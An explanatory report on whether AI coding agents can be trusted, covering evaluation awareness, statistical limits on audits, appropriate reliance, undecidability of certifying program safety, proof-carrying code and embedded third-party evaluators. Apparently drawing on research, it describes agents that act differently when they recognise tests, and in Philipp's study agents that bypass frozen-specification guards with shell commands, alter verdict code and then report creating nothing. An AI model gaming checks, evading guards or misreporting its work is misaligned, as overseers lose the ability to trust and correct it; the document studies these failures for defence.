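With 300 clean patches and an agent that misses one test in five, he can conclude only that r is below 5%. To lower the bound to 1%, he needs the following numbers.

| Share of tests that the agent takes for real use | Clean patches needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 300 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 20% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 30,000 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

Varied and realistic tests therefore help by raising m, and the auditor can gain more from disguising his trial than from lengthening it. Tasks from the company's own backlog are a natural choice. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, an implausible task reveals a test more than an unrealistic setting does. The need to estimate m is the weak point. The auditor could ask the agent to sort tests from real tasks, but an agent that hid its ability to tell them apart would seem to miss more tests than it does, and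 the bound would be too optimistic.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit that needs no assumption about the agent's motives. Let R be whether a task belongs to a test or to real use, each equally likely, and let Z be everything that the agent observes. Their *mutual information* I(Z; R) measures how much the agent's observations reveal about R. It is zero if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they reveal everything. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most

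√(2 × I(Z; R)).

If the mutual information is 0.0001, the limit is 1.4 percentage points, so an agent that fails at most 1% of the time in the trial fails at most 2.4% of the time in use. At 0.5 or above, the limit reaches 100 points and rules nothing out. The models in *EvalDetectBench* were far from the low values at which the limit is useful. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that an agent that misbehaved only when a task looked sufficiently real could fail at least 53 percentage points more often in use than in tests.

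Monitoring in use can reduce the mutual information to zero if the developer lets the agent finish a real patch and only then decides at random whether to examine it in full. Nothing the agent observed can have revealed her choice, so the examined patches are a fair sample of all its patches. If she examines 300 and all are clean, the failure rate in use over that period was very probably below 1%, whether the agent is sound or conditional. This is the best case for trusting a clean record, because the agent could not have selectively behaved better on the patches she examined.

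A developer who fully examines only a sample of an agent's patches may still merge a bad one, either because she didn't select it or because she missed a well-hidden fault. The sample also covers only the circumstances that have arisen so far, and the agent may behave differently if the examinations stop.

Evidence about internal reasoning could in principle distinguish two agents that behave identically. Santos-Grueiro argues that it does so if their internal activity differs on the tested tasks, but does not claim that current tools are good enough to guarantee anything. All six models studied by Heidari and colleagues represented the difference between tests and use, so an auditor who finds this representation in an agent learns little about whether the agent acts on it.

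Researchers can learn more from a test by altering the model's internal signal that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during one. The model then behaved as it did with real users. A sound agent's behaviour should not change in this way. Højmark and colleagues use a similar method but change the model's beliefs through training. Either approach can distinguish agents that ordinary tests cannot, though researchers have checked them mainly on models with a deliberately implanted tendency. Both require access to the model itself, which the vendor has but the auditor usually lacks.

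### Stated trust and actual reliance

A record that warrants trust is useful only if people respond to it well. Someone relies *appropriately* on an AI system if she follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and argue that neither a person's stated trust nor the rate at which she accepts advice is a good substitute for that measure.

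Suppose two developers each receive 100 patches from an AI agent, and 90 of the patches are good. One developer merges exactly the 90 good ones. The other merges 90 at random, so she can expect about 81 good patches and 9 bad ones. Both accept 90% of the patches, which matches the agent's success rate. If each good patch saves an hour and each bad one loses 99 hours, the first developer gains 90 hours and the second can expect to lose about 810. The second developer's level of trust is well calibrated, but it doesn't help her because she can't tell which patches are good.

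The developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment had more of this trouble as code became more complex. In Raees and Papangelis's review, measures meant to help people judge AI output, such as added explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so it is unclear how far the results apply to professional developers.

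Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, studied why people's reliance on AI can differ from their trust in it. They showed eight graduate students pairs of explanations of electrical engineering, one from a person and one from an AI system, in correct and incorrect versions. Sometimes they hid the source or swapped the labels. In interviews, the students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often. One said AI was terrible at mathematics but was the only option at two in the morning. Others used it to avoid looking incompetent. The study had eight participants and measured no effects, so it can suggest reasons but not show how much each one matters. It also did not observe reliance directly, because it used students' own accounts of their habits.

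*CRiDiT* tries to track the mismatch as it happens by subtracting an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. Its designers logged 144 steps over fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and legal tasks. The gap narrowed in all six cases where a user seemed to trust the AI too much and the AI then corrected itself. This may reveal little about the users, because the trustworthiness estimate depends on an observer's judgements. If the observer marked a correction as good evidence, that estimate would rise and the gap would narrow even if the user felt the same as before.

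How much people say they trust an AI agent can differ from how much they rely on it, because stated trust is an overall impression and each decision to rely on the agent has its own pressures. A developer may merge a patch from an agent she distrusts because of a deadline, because her employer told her to, or because she doesn't understand the code well enough to object. She may also trust the agent but write a patch herself because she enjoys the work. An auditor therefore has to measure how many bad patches developers catch, and can't infer it from how much they say they trust the agent.

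### What would settle the matter

A developer can often decide whether to trust the agent for her own purposes by examining randomly chosen real patches. For the internal script, where she could tolerate a 20% failure rate, about 15 clean examinations are enough. For the bank's login page, where her limit was 0.1%, she would need about 3,000, so in practice she will have to keep reading every patch. She doesn't need to know why the agent behaves well as long as her code, the agent and the examinations stay much the same. If any of them changes, she has to start counting again.

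The auditor has to decide before most of that evidence exists, and for people whose circumstances he can't foresee. He needs a result that would probably have been different if the agent's good behaviour were conditional. A trial of tasks that the agent can't tell from real work would qualify. So would a report from an independent evaluator, with access to the model, that the agent behaves the same when its beliefs about the grader change. He can also make random examinations a condition of approval, so that the company can later correct part of his decision.

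If he can get none of these, he may have to withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that did so in 2026. The evaluator considered its results unreliable because the advanced model it was testing so often stated that it was in a test, and it declined to assess whether the model was misaligned.

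## Whether a system's future compliance can be certified

An auditor who judges an agent only by its past behaviour cannot be sure what it will do next. If the agent submits a program, the auditor can read all of the code before it runs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that an auditor who accepts only checkable evidence still cannot approve every program that will keep the rules and none that will break them, however long he studies the code.

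These programs are the agent's output, such as a patch or a script, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent works or what its goals are.

### Three rules and two rulebooks

Pérez-Acle assumes a programming language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and considers three rules separately.

- *Safety*: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation, such as deleting the customer database.
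- *Confidentiality*: the program's published output doesn't depend on a secret. If the secret is a single bit, the complete output must be the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. Differences in timing don't count.
- *Response*: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input. There is no deadline, and the answer need not be a good one.

The gatekeeper has one rulebook for clearing programs and another for refusing them. Each verdict needs a certificate. For example, a certificate that a program deletes the database could be the number of steps it takes, which the gatekeeper can check by running the program in isolation for that many steps. Finding a certificate may take any amount of time. A rulebook is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it covers every program for which its verdict is correct.

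### What evidence can confirm

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

No form of evidence can confirm the safety of every safe program. For any program M, we can build a second program that runs M in isolation and deletes the database if M stops. The second program is safe exactly when M runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, the gatekeeper could run M while searching for a certificate for the second program. Either M would stop or the search would find a certificate, so the gatekeeper would learn whether M ever stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This construction comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016).

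Confidentiality is harder to check because even a leak may leave no conclusive evidence. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, it first runs M and publishes a 0 only if M stops. If M runs forever, the 0 appears only when the bit is 0, so the program's output reveals the secret. But no observer can be sure of this, because a missing 0 might only be late. Compliance is no easier to confirm, since a program that runs M and then publishes the secret complies only if M never stops.

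For the response rule, too, there is no general way to confirm either compliance or violation. A program that runs M and answers only if M stops will break the rule if M runs forever, but a waiting customer can't distinguish it from a slow program. Another program takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and answers unless M has stopped by then, in which case it hangs. This program complies only if M never stops, and its answers to the first million inputs don't show what it will do with larger ones.

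These results rule out a method that works for every program, but many individual cases are easy to decide. For example, a program with no command that could delete anything is safe, and two outputs that begin with different entries prove a leak.

Rice's theorem of 1953 already implied that a perfect gatekeeper was impossible. As Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length. Pérez-Acle adds that evidence can confirm a category of visible behaviour only if a finite record settles each case and nothing the program does later can reverse that result.

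An auditor can write a rule that a finite record can confirm, such as "On this input, log an approval before doing anything else," instead of one that it can't, such as "Never delete the database without approval." But a program that satisfies the first rule might still log its approval and then delete the database, so the rule that is easier to certify also guarantees less.

### A program whose safety is an open problem

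Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 = 3 + 5. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved that there are none. Pérez-Acle uses the conjecture to build a very simple program, which would work as follows in the running example.

1. Start with n = 4.
2. Look for two primes that add up to n.
3. If there are none, delete the customer database. Otherwise, add 2 to n and return to step 2.

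This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so an auditor can understand every line and still be unable to clear it. Testing doesn't help much either. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, enough to check every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never misbehaved. The same test did catch a program that looked for a square of at least one million and misbehaved at step 1,001.

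A new proof can make such a program certifiable. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture in September: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. If the program looked for exceptions to this weaker statement instead, the auditor could now certify it.

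Such a certificate may be enormous and take a long time to find, but it can still be quick to check. One could write a similar program that looks for exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. Mathematicians worked for more than a century to find a proof, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

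The certificate must also prove the right statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, and six checkers accepted a proof of the misstated version. The misstatement used a form of subtraction that turns negative results into zero, so 3 + 3 counted as a way to make 20. An auditor who read only the theorem's title would have cleared the database program while Goldbach's conjecture was still unproved.

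### Every sound rulebook omits a safe program

No sound rulebook, however long, covers every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that if a sound rulebook's checking procedure takes n bits to write down, the rulebook omits a safe program of about n bits. The omitted program, q, contains a copy of the checking procedure, searches for a certificate that would clear q itself, and deletes the database if it finds one.

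1. If the rulebook cleared q, there would be a certificate for q to find, and q would delete the database. A sound rulebook therefore doesn't clear q.
2. So no certificate exists, and q searches forever without deleting anything.
3. Hence q is safe, but the rulebook omits it.

The program needs only the checking procedure and a fixed amount of extra code. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, which were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code was about 940 characters each time.

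Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can conclude from this argument that q is safe. Similarly, people who trust Panigrahy and Sharan's system can solve a problem that it cannot. The auditor could add q to the rulebook by name, but the longer rulebook would omit another safe program, built from the longer rulebook's own checking procedure. A sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs, because if it omitted only finitely many, the auditor could complete it by listing them.

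Losing q matters little, since no developer needs a program that deletes the database when it is given permission to run. The proof doesn't show how many useful programs a rulebook omits. That number depends on the rulebook and on what people want to write.

### What a time limit changes

Suppose the company stops every program after T steps. The gatekeeper can then determine whether a program follows each rule by running it for T steps. Safety takes one run, confidentiality takes two, and response takes one for each relevant input. No method, including reading the code, can be both always right and much faster on every program.

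The proof uses a self-referring program like Panigrahy and Sharan's. The program runs the gatekeeper's method on its own code, then deletes the database if the method clears the code and does nothing if the method rejects it. Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act is therefore wrong, so a method that is always right must take on the order of T steps.

Pérez-Acle tested eight methods, each against the program designed to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the method that ran the program for the full limit was right, and one that ran it for half the limit was wrong every time. If the limit is one hour, the company may therefore do just as well by running the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that can block the forbidden operation. A faster check must give a wrong answer or no answer for some programs.

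Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check everything they might do. But a program with only 100 bits of memory can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a method that is always right about such programs may need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers restrict AI systems to designs that always halt, so that their behaviour can in principle be checked exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this would certify one fixed system but not whatever it became after modifying itself, and proves that no algorithm can predict for every system whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. An auditor may not need a lasting certificate, because he can treat each modification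 as a new program and require a new certificate before it takes effect. This would block some harmless improvements, but he wouldn't have to predict every future version.

### A list between what must and what may be admitted

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues that because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm, no algorithm can contain a superintelligent system. That conclusion doesn't hold for a gatekeeper who can refuse programs, because refusing all of them prevents any harm they could cause. The difficulty is admitting enough useful programs without admitting a harmful one.

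Pérez-Acle therefore separates the programs that the gatekeeper *must* admit, O, from those that he *may* admit, P. He needs a checkable set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Suppose the company must accept short scripts that add up invoices. The auditor's list of admitted scripts could contain exactly those that use only a few approved commands, with no loops and no command that deletes anything. He can check these conditions by reading a script, and every script that meets them is safe and eventually finishes. The list excludes the Goldbach program, which the company never promised to accept. If the company promised to admit *every* safe program, O would equal P and no such list could exist.

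A crude list of approved systems can leave out many compliant ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on systems with only a few possible states, where exact answers are available. A list of systems without the forbidden operation included 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of systems that publish nothing included 35.3% of the compliant three-state systems and 10.9% of the five-state ones.

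### Random programs and hostile ones

The theorems don't show how often hard cases arise. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and cleared it if nothing bad happened. These are the results for the longest programs.

| Steps in the test | Share of unsafe programs that the test cleared |
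|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | None |

This is reassuring for a developer who expects programs like these. A random program that passes the 8-step test has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, already below her 1% threshold. If it passes a 32-step test, the chance is about 0.003%.

Longer tests didn't help with one kind of confidentiality error. At every test length from 64 steps up, the test wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At the two longest test lengths that Pérez-Acle examined in detail, all the wrongly refused programs published the same endless output for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

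Two features of the simulation make the safety results look better than they might be for real software. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true status the available methods could not establish, and these may include some of the hardest cases. Random instructions also rarely produce long delays, but people often write programs that wait on purpose, such as a billing script that does nothing unusual until 1 January.

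The results are much less reassuring to someone who assumes the worst about the agent. An attacker who knows the length of the test can start the program with a countdown that outlasts it. In Pérez-Acle's language, a countdown from 500 delays the forbidden operation until step 1,003, so the program would pass a 1,000-step test. A reviewer might notice a plain countdown, but the attacker could replace it with a puzzle that is much harder to analyse.

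### Refusing whatever lacks a certificate

The practical reply is to require a program's author to show that it is safe. The company can accept only programs that come with a certificate or are written in a language restricted enough to check. Some safe programs have no certificate, but this doesn't matter as long as the company can do without them.

The Linux operating system already works roughly like this. Users can load small *eBPF* programs into its kernel, the core of the system, but only if an automatic verifier can establish that they are safe. The verifier also refuses some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that writes data twice into an 800-byte space. The first write takes up u bytes. The second starts at position u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it can never go past u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier tracks the second write's start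 and length separately. It records that each can be anything from 0 to 800, calculates that the write might reach 1,600, and refuses the program.

Developers have to work around these refusals. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 revisions that developers made to popular projects after the verifier refused safe code. In 27 of them, the developers had to restructure a program that was too large or complex for the verifier. The team behind another program, BMC, had to split it into seven. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the verifier's error message identifies the operation where verification stopped, but the cause is at an earlier instruction, which the developer has to find by hand.

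With *proof-carrying code*, a program's author can instead supply the proof that the verifier failed to find. The proof for the 800-byte program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, reported that proofs got 403 of 512 previously refused programs accepted. The largest proofs, at up to 8.4 megabytes, took about three seconds to check. However, Sun told another Linux developer that many of the 512 came from the same source code compiled with different settings, so the success rate for distinct programs is unclear.

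*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents. A company would fix a policy, and the agent would attach a short certificate to each action the policy covers. The makers could design the agent however they liked, and the company wouldn't need to see inside it.

AI is also making proofs faster to write. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. The work took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that formalizing a 166-page mathematical paper by OpenAI took 17 hours, compared with an estimated 132,800 hours of human work. That comparison is very rough, because it compares human labour with elapsed time on an unstated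 number of machines and relies on a guess about how much harder research papers are to formalize than textbooks.

By the developer's earlier figures, the company loses 99 times as much by merging a bad patch as by refusing a good one. Strict refusal is therefore worthwhile if it turns away fewer than 99 good patches for each bad one it stops, leaving aside the effort of producing and checking proofs. A coding agent may reduce the loss from refusals by rewriting a refused patch until it passes, which the eBPF developers had to do themselves.

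But the company must be able to rely on the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in a checker that Sun proposed for Linux, and showed that a forged certificate could make it accept an unsafe program.

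## Whether checking removes trust or moves it

With a checker like Sun's, Linux users would no longer have to trust whoever wrote an eBPF program, but they would have to trust the checker, including any bugs it has. Some people still see checking as a way to do without trust. They argue that if a developer accepts only patches with a valid proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote them, because a sound check works even against an agent trying to fool her. Others reply that she has only moved her trust to the checker, the statement of what the patch must do, and the people who supplied both. Similarly, the client in Pritchard's example doesn't trust the careless tax adviser, but presumably trusts the boss who audits him.

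The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must work correctly for the check to be valid but is not itself checked. Checking can remove the need for trust only if the trusted base can be empty. If it can't, the developer needs to know whether she is better off trusting what remains in it than she would be without the check.

### A compiler that hides its own fault

A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary that a machine can run but people can hardly read. A reviewer who reads a program's source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed in three stages how that assumption can fail without leaving a trace in any source code.

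1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and it can carry any amount of extra code along with it.
2. The C compiler is itself written in C, so the existing binary compiles each new version. Suppose its maintainers want it to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The first new version has to state the number. Once they have a binary built from that version, they can delete the number from the source code and define the symbol in terms of itself. The number 11 survives only in the binary.
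3. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password of Thompson's choosing. A second addition recognised the compiler itself and inserted both additions into it. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete both additions from the source code, and the binary will put them back into every later compiler.

Anyone could then read the source code of the login program and the compiler, line by line, and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that an attacker could do the same thing at a lower level, even in the hardware's own code, where it would be harder to detect.

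The lecture proves that reading source code is not enough, which is a weaker claim than its moral. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation later described a countermeasure. A tester who suspects a compiler can take its source code and compile it with a second compiler from another maker, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect binary came from that source code, and compiling is repeatable, the final result should match the suspect binary bit for bit. The tester still has to assume that the second compiler doesn't contain the same hidden code. But she has moved her trust to a safer assumption, because an attacker would have to tamper with two unrelated compilers instead of one.

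Pranav V and colleagues apply Thompson's point to teams of coding agents, in which one agent writes the design, another the code and a third the tests. A developer who approves the design and never rereads it still relies on the agent that wrote it, because the later code follows from that design. A doubtful assumption may do no harm while the agents are discussing the design, but once they have written code that depends on it, later agents treat it as settled. This can happen without any attacker, and the developer may not find a mistaken assumption by reading the final patch.

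### A proof that a formula has no solution

Thompson's argument seems especially damaging if AI agents write the checkers as well as the code. Philipp (2026) had agents write both in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, which concerns *solvers*, programs that look for values that make a formula true. A security analyst might write a formula that is true only if an attacker can reach the customer database. If the solver finds such values, they describe the attack, and anyone can check them. If it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, the analyst has nothing to check, and a fault in the solver could lead her to believe wrongly that the database is safe.

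The solver can fill this gap by printing a certificate with its answer. Philipp illustrates one with a formula about two true-or-false variables, x and y. All four of these clauses must hold.

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps, each with a hint that lists the clauses it needs.

- Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. To check it, suppose that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true.
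- Step 6 adds a contradiction, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 requires x to be true, and clause 3 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. So the formula has no solution.

A person could also have tried all four combinations of values. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, but a certificate might still be short. Some certificates are very long, and the largest in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes. Even then, the checker doesn't have to search for the clauses it needs, because the hints identify them. A program that only follows hints can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

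### Agents that build the checkers

Philipp's agents, most running Claude Opus 5.5, built two checkers for nearly every kind of certificate. They worked first in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every theorem. There they wrote a specification, a proof that an accepted certificate guarantees the solver's claim, and a reference checker. Other agents then wrote a much faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs meet their specifications. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs.

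Philipp assumed that the agents might make mistakes or cheat, for example by weakening a specification until it was trivial to satisfy. Four rules guard against this.

- A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate.
- Reviewers freeze each specification, after which the system refuses changes by the agents who have to meet it.
- An agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count. A separate agent rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats the tests.
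- Each product comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything its guarantee still depends on. The list includes any statement that a proof assumes instead of proving, and a tool raises an error if it finds such an assumption in the code but not in the manifest.

The checking was still circular in one way. The fast checkers had been approved using Verus, which relies on a solver called z3, and z3 is the kind of program they were supposed to check. The agents therefore extended z3 to print a certificate for each answer. Philipp accepted an answer only if a checker that doesn't depend on Verus had also accepted its certificate. Another program checked that the formula z3 received matched Verus's intermediate version of the code.

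### What the checkers accepted and what they exposed

The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages. This took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages. Three of the packages were the fast checkers themselves, and the other 17 were small examples from Philipp's own tutorial or from an agent's survey of Verus. The perfect score therefore shows that the method can cover the code it was designed for, but it is little evidence of how the method would do on software in general.

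A second set of tests used *answer-set programming*, in which a solver looks for sets of facts that fit a list of rules and may report that one of them is the best possible. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 runs. Another 31 runs produced no valid proof, and the solver did not attempt a proof in another 322 runs because it didn't support the chosen options. The user gets no certified answer in these cases, so no wrong answer is certified.

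Philipp also found faults in three proof checkers that other people already rely on. Each accepted "proofs" that solvable formulas had no solution. One of them, drat-trim, misread a formula that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false. The file listed the second requirement as −010, and drat-trim read the number in base eight because of the leading zero, which turned 10 into 8. It then found that variable 8 had to be both true and false and declared the formula unsolvable. An analyst who used drat-trim because she didn't trust her solver would have had a certificate for a false answer.

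Five solvers also had faults. Four of them, including z3 and clasp, wrongly reported that some formulas had no solution. The fifth, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it received. Even Philipp's verified checker accepted such a proof, because it received only Sundance's version of the problem. Philipp reported most of these faults on 18 November 2026, and the maintainers of z3 and clasp fixed several of them within three days.

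### Attacks on the process

To find out what a dishonest agent could get away with, Philipp planted defects of several kinds and recorded which ones the system accepted.

| Planted defect | Number planted | Number accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a solvable formula | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in the translation from program to solver query | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
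| Hidden assumption in place of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers stopped every false certificate. All six leaks were in the ordinary software and procedures around them.

- The guard on frozen specifications blocked the agents' editing tools, but not simple shell commands that changed the same files.
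- The search for hidden assumptions skipped some types of file.
- It also missed an assumption that ran over two lines.
- No program looked for empty or meaningless tests.
- Agents ran the check on translations because their instructions told them to, and no rule enforced it.
- The proof of each checker didn't cover the last few lines of code, which print the verdict. An altered checker could reject a certificate and still print that it had verified it.

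After repairs, the system stopped every planted defect. This is only weak evidence that it would stop new attacks, because the repairs targeted those same defects. The guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could in principle alter a protected file and the record that is supposed to reveal the change.

Philipp had first tried to use AI agents as attackers, but safety training made most of them refuse or stop. One did change the code that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. Another agent was only trying to clean up after an attack. When a guard refused its command, it tried a different one that the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. For both agents, bypassing a proof checker was easier than fooling one.

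### What stayed in the trusted base

Philipp's own verdict is that "zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it." The certificates, the solvers that produce them, and most of the agents' code and proofs no longer have to be right. These parts still do:

- Isabelle's kernel, the program that turns its definitions into code, and the compilers
- Verus's front end, which translates Rust into its intermediate form, and its standard library
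- the parsers that read input files
- the code that prints verdicts
- the tools that protect specifications and check manifests
- the specifications, and the copies of them that the Rust checkers use

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust, but a person can instead read the specifications and their copies, which come to about 5,100 lines, less than 4% as many. However, the trusted parsers, verdict code and protective tools add another 9,800 lines, which no person read. Philipp relied on a second version of each parser or on extensive tests. In one parser without a second version, a reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors, and the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of those 15 could have led the system to accept a false claim, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

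Verus's front end has at least three known bugs that let a program pass verification with a false claim. When this happens, z3 correctly solves the wrong formula, so its certificate is valid and every later check succeeds. Philipp's checkers have some protection because a checker built without Verus confirms their results. A developer who used Verus to verify her agent's patch would usually have no second way to confirm the result.

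### Why a wrong specification passes every check

Philipp's checks, like the proof that every invoice carried a valid date, can establish that something meets its specification but not that the specification expresses what a person wanted, and freezing a wrong specification does not correct it.

Extra checkers don't protect against errors in a specification they share, either. Suppose that each of two checkers has a 1% chance of containing a serious bug. If the bugs are independent, the chance that both checkers have one is 0.01%. But if there is also a 1% chance that the specification is wrong, the overall risk stays at about 1%, however many checkers the agents build.

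A specification can also be correct but incomplete. Philipp's specification requires only that the formula have no solution whenever the checker accepts a certificate. A checker could reject valid certificates whenever the input contained a secret word, or copy confidential input to an outsider, and its correctness proof would still hold. Similarly, a coding agent could prove that its patch adds up every invoice correctly, even though the patch also sends customers' addresses to a stranger. The developer could rule that out only if she thought of it, as with any incomplete contract.

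Tests and reviews reduce the trust that a specification requires. Philipp compared the specification for answer-set programs with a solver's behaviour on 958 small programs and found no disagreement. The specification for Verus's translation step failed four of its six reviews. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a false proof that the system reported as fully certified. The agents' own check had reported complete success every time. Nearly all the reviewing agents ran the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed, so they may have missed the same errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of a model tend to fail on the same tasks.

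Even an official standard can contain errors. Philipp's agents found a misplaced parenthesis in the published definition of one operation in the solvers' common language. Somebody has to read the specification and judge whether it expresses what they meant. This is far less work than reading all the code, but it still requires trusting a person's judgment.

### From the user to the auditor to the vendor

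The developer has no certificate to check for many of her questions, such as whether her agent would behave the same if it thought nobody was testing it. She has to rely on people who can examine the model. She trusts her company's auditor, who may rely on an outside assessor, who depends on the access and information the vendor provides. By Jacovi and Miller's definition, her trust in the agent is warranted only if a worse agent would have led to a different report, so evidence of problems must be able to reach her through everyone in that chain.

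Two vendors set up arrangements of this kind in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto their conclusions.

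Two METR publications of 5 November show what an assessor can and can't pass on. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who could see it might have reached a different conclusion. Without it, the reader has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

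METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in the other publication, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is useful evidence that an assessor can report unwelcome findings under this arrangement, although a disagreement about a more serious risk would be a harder test.

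OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already proposed in September that assessors give a company time to fix problems before publishing them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but during it customers keep relying on a system that both its vendor and its assessor know is faulty.

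Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or human control. The team will have narrower access than an employee, limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

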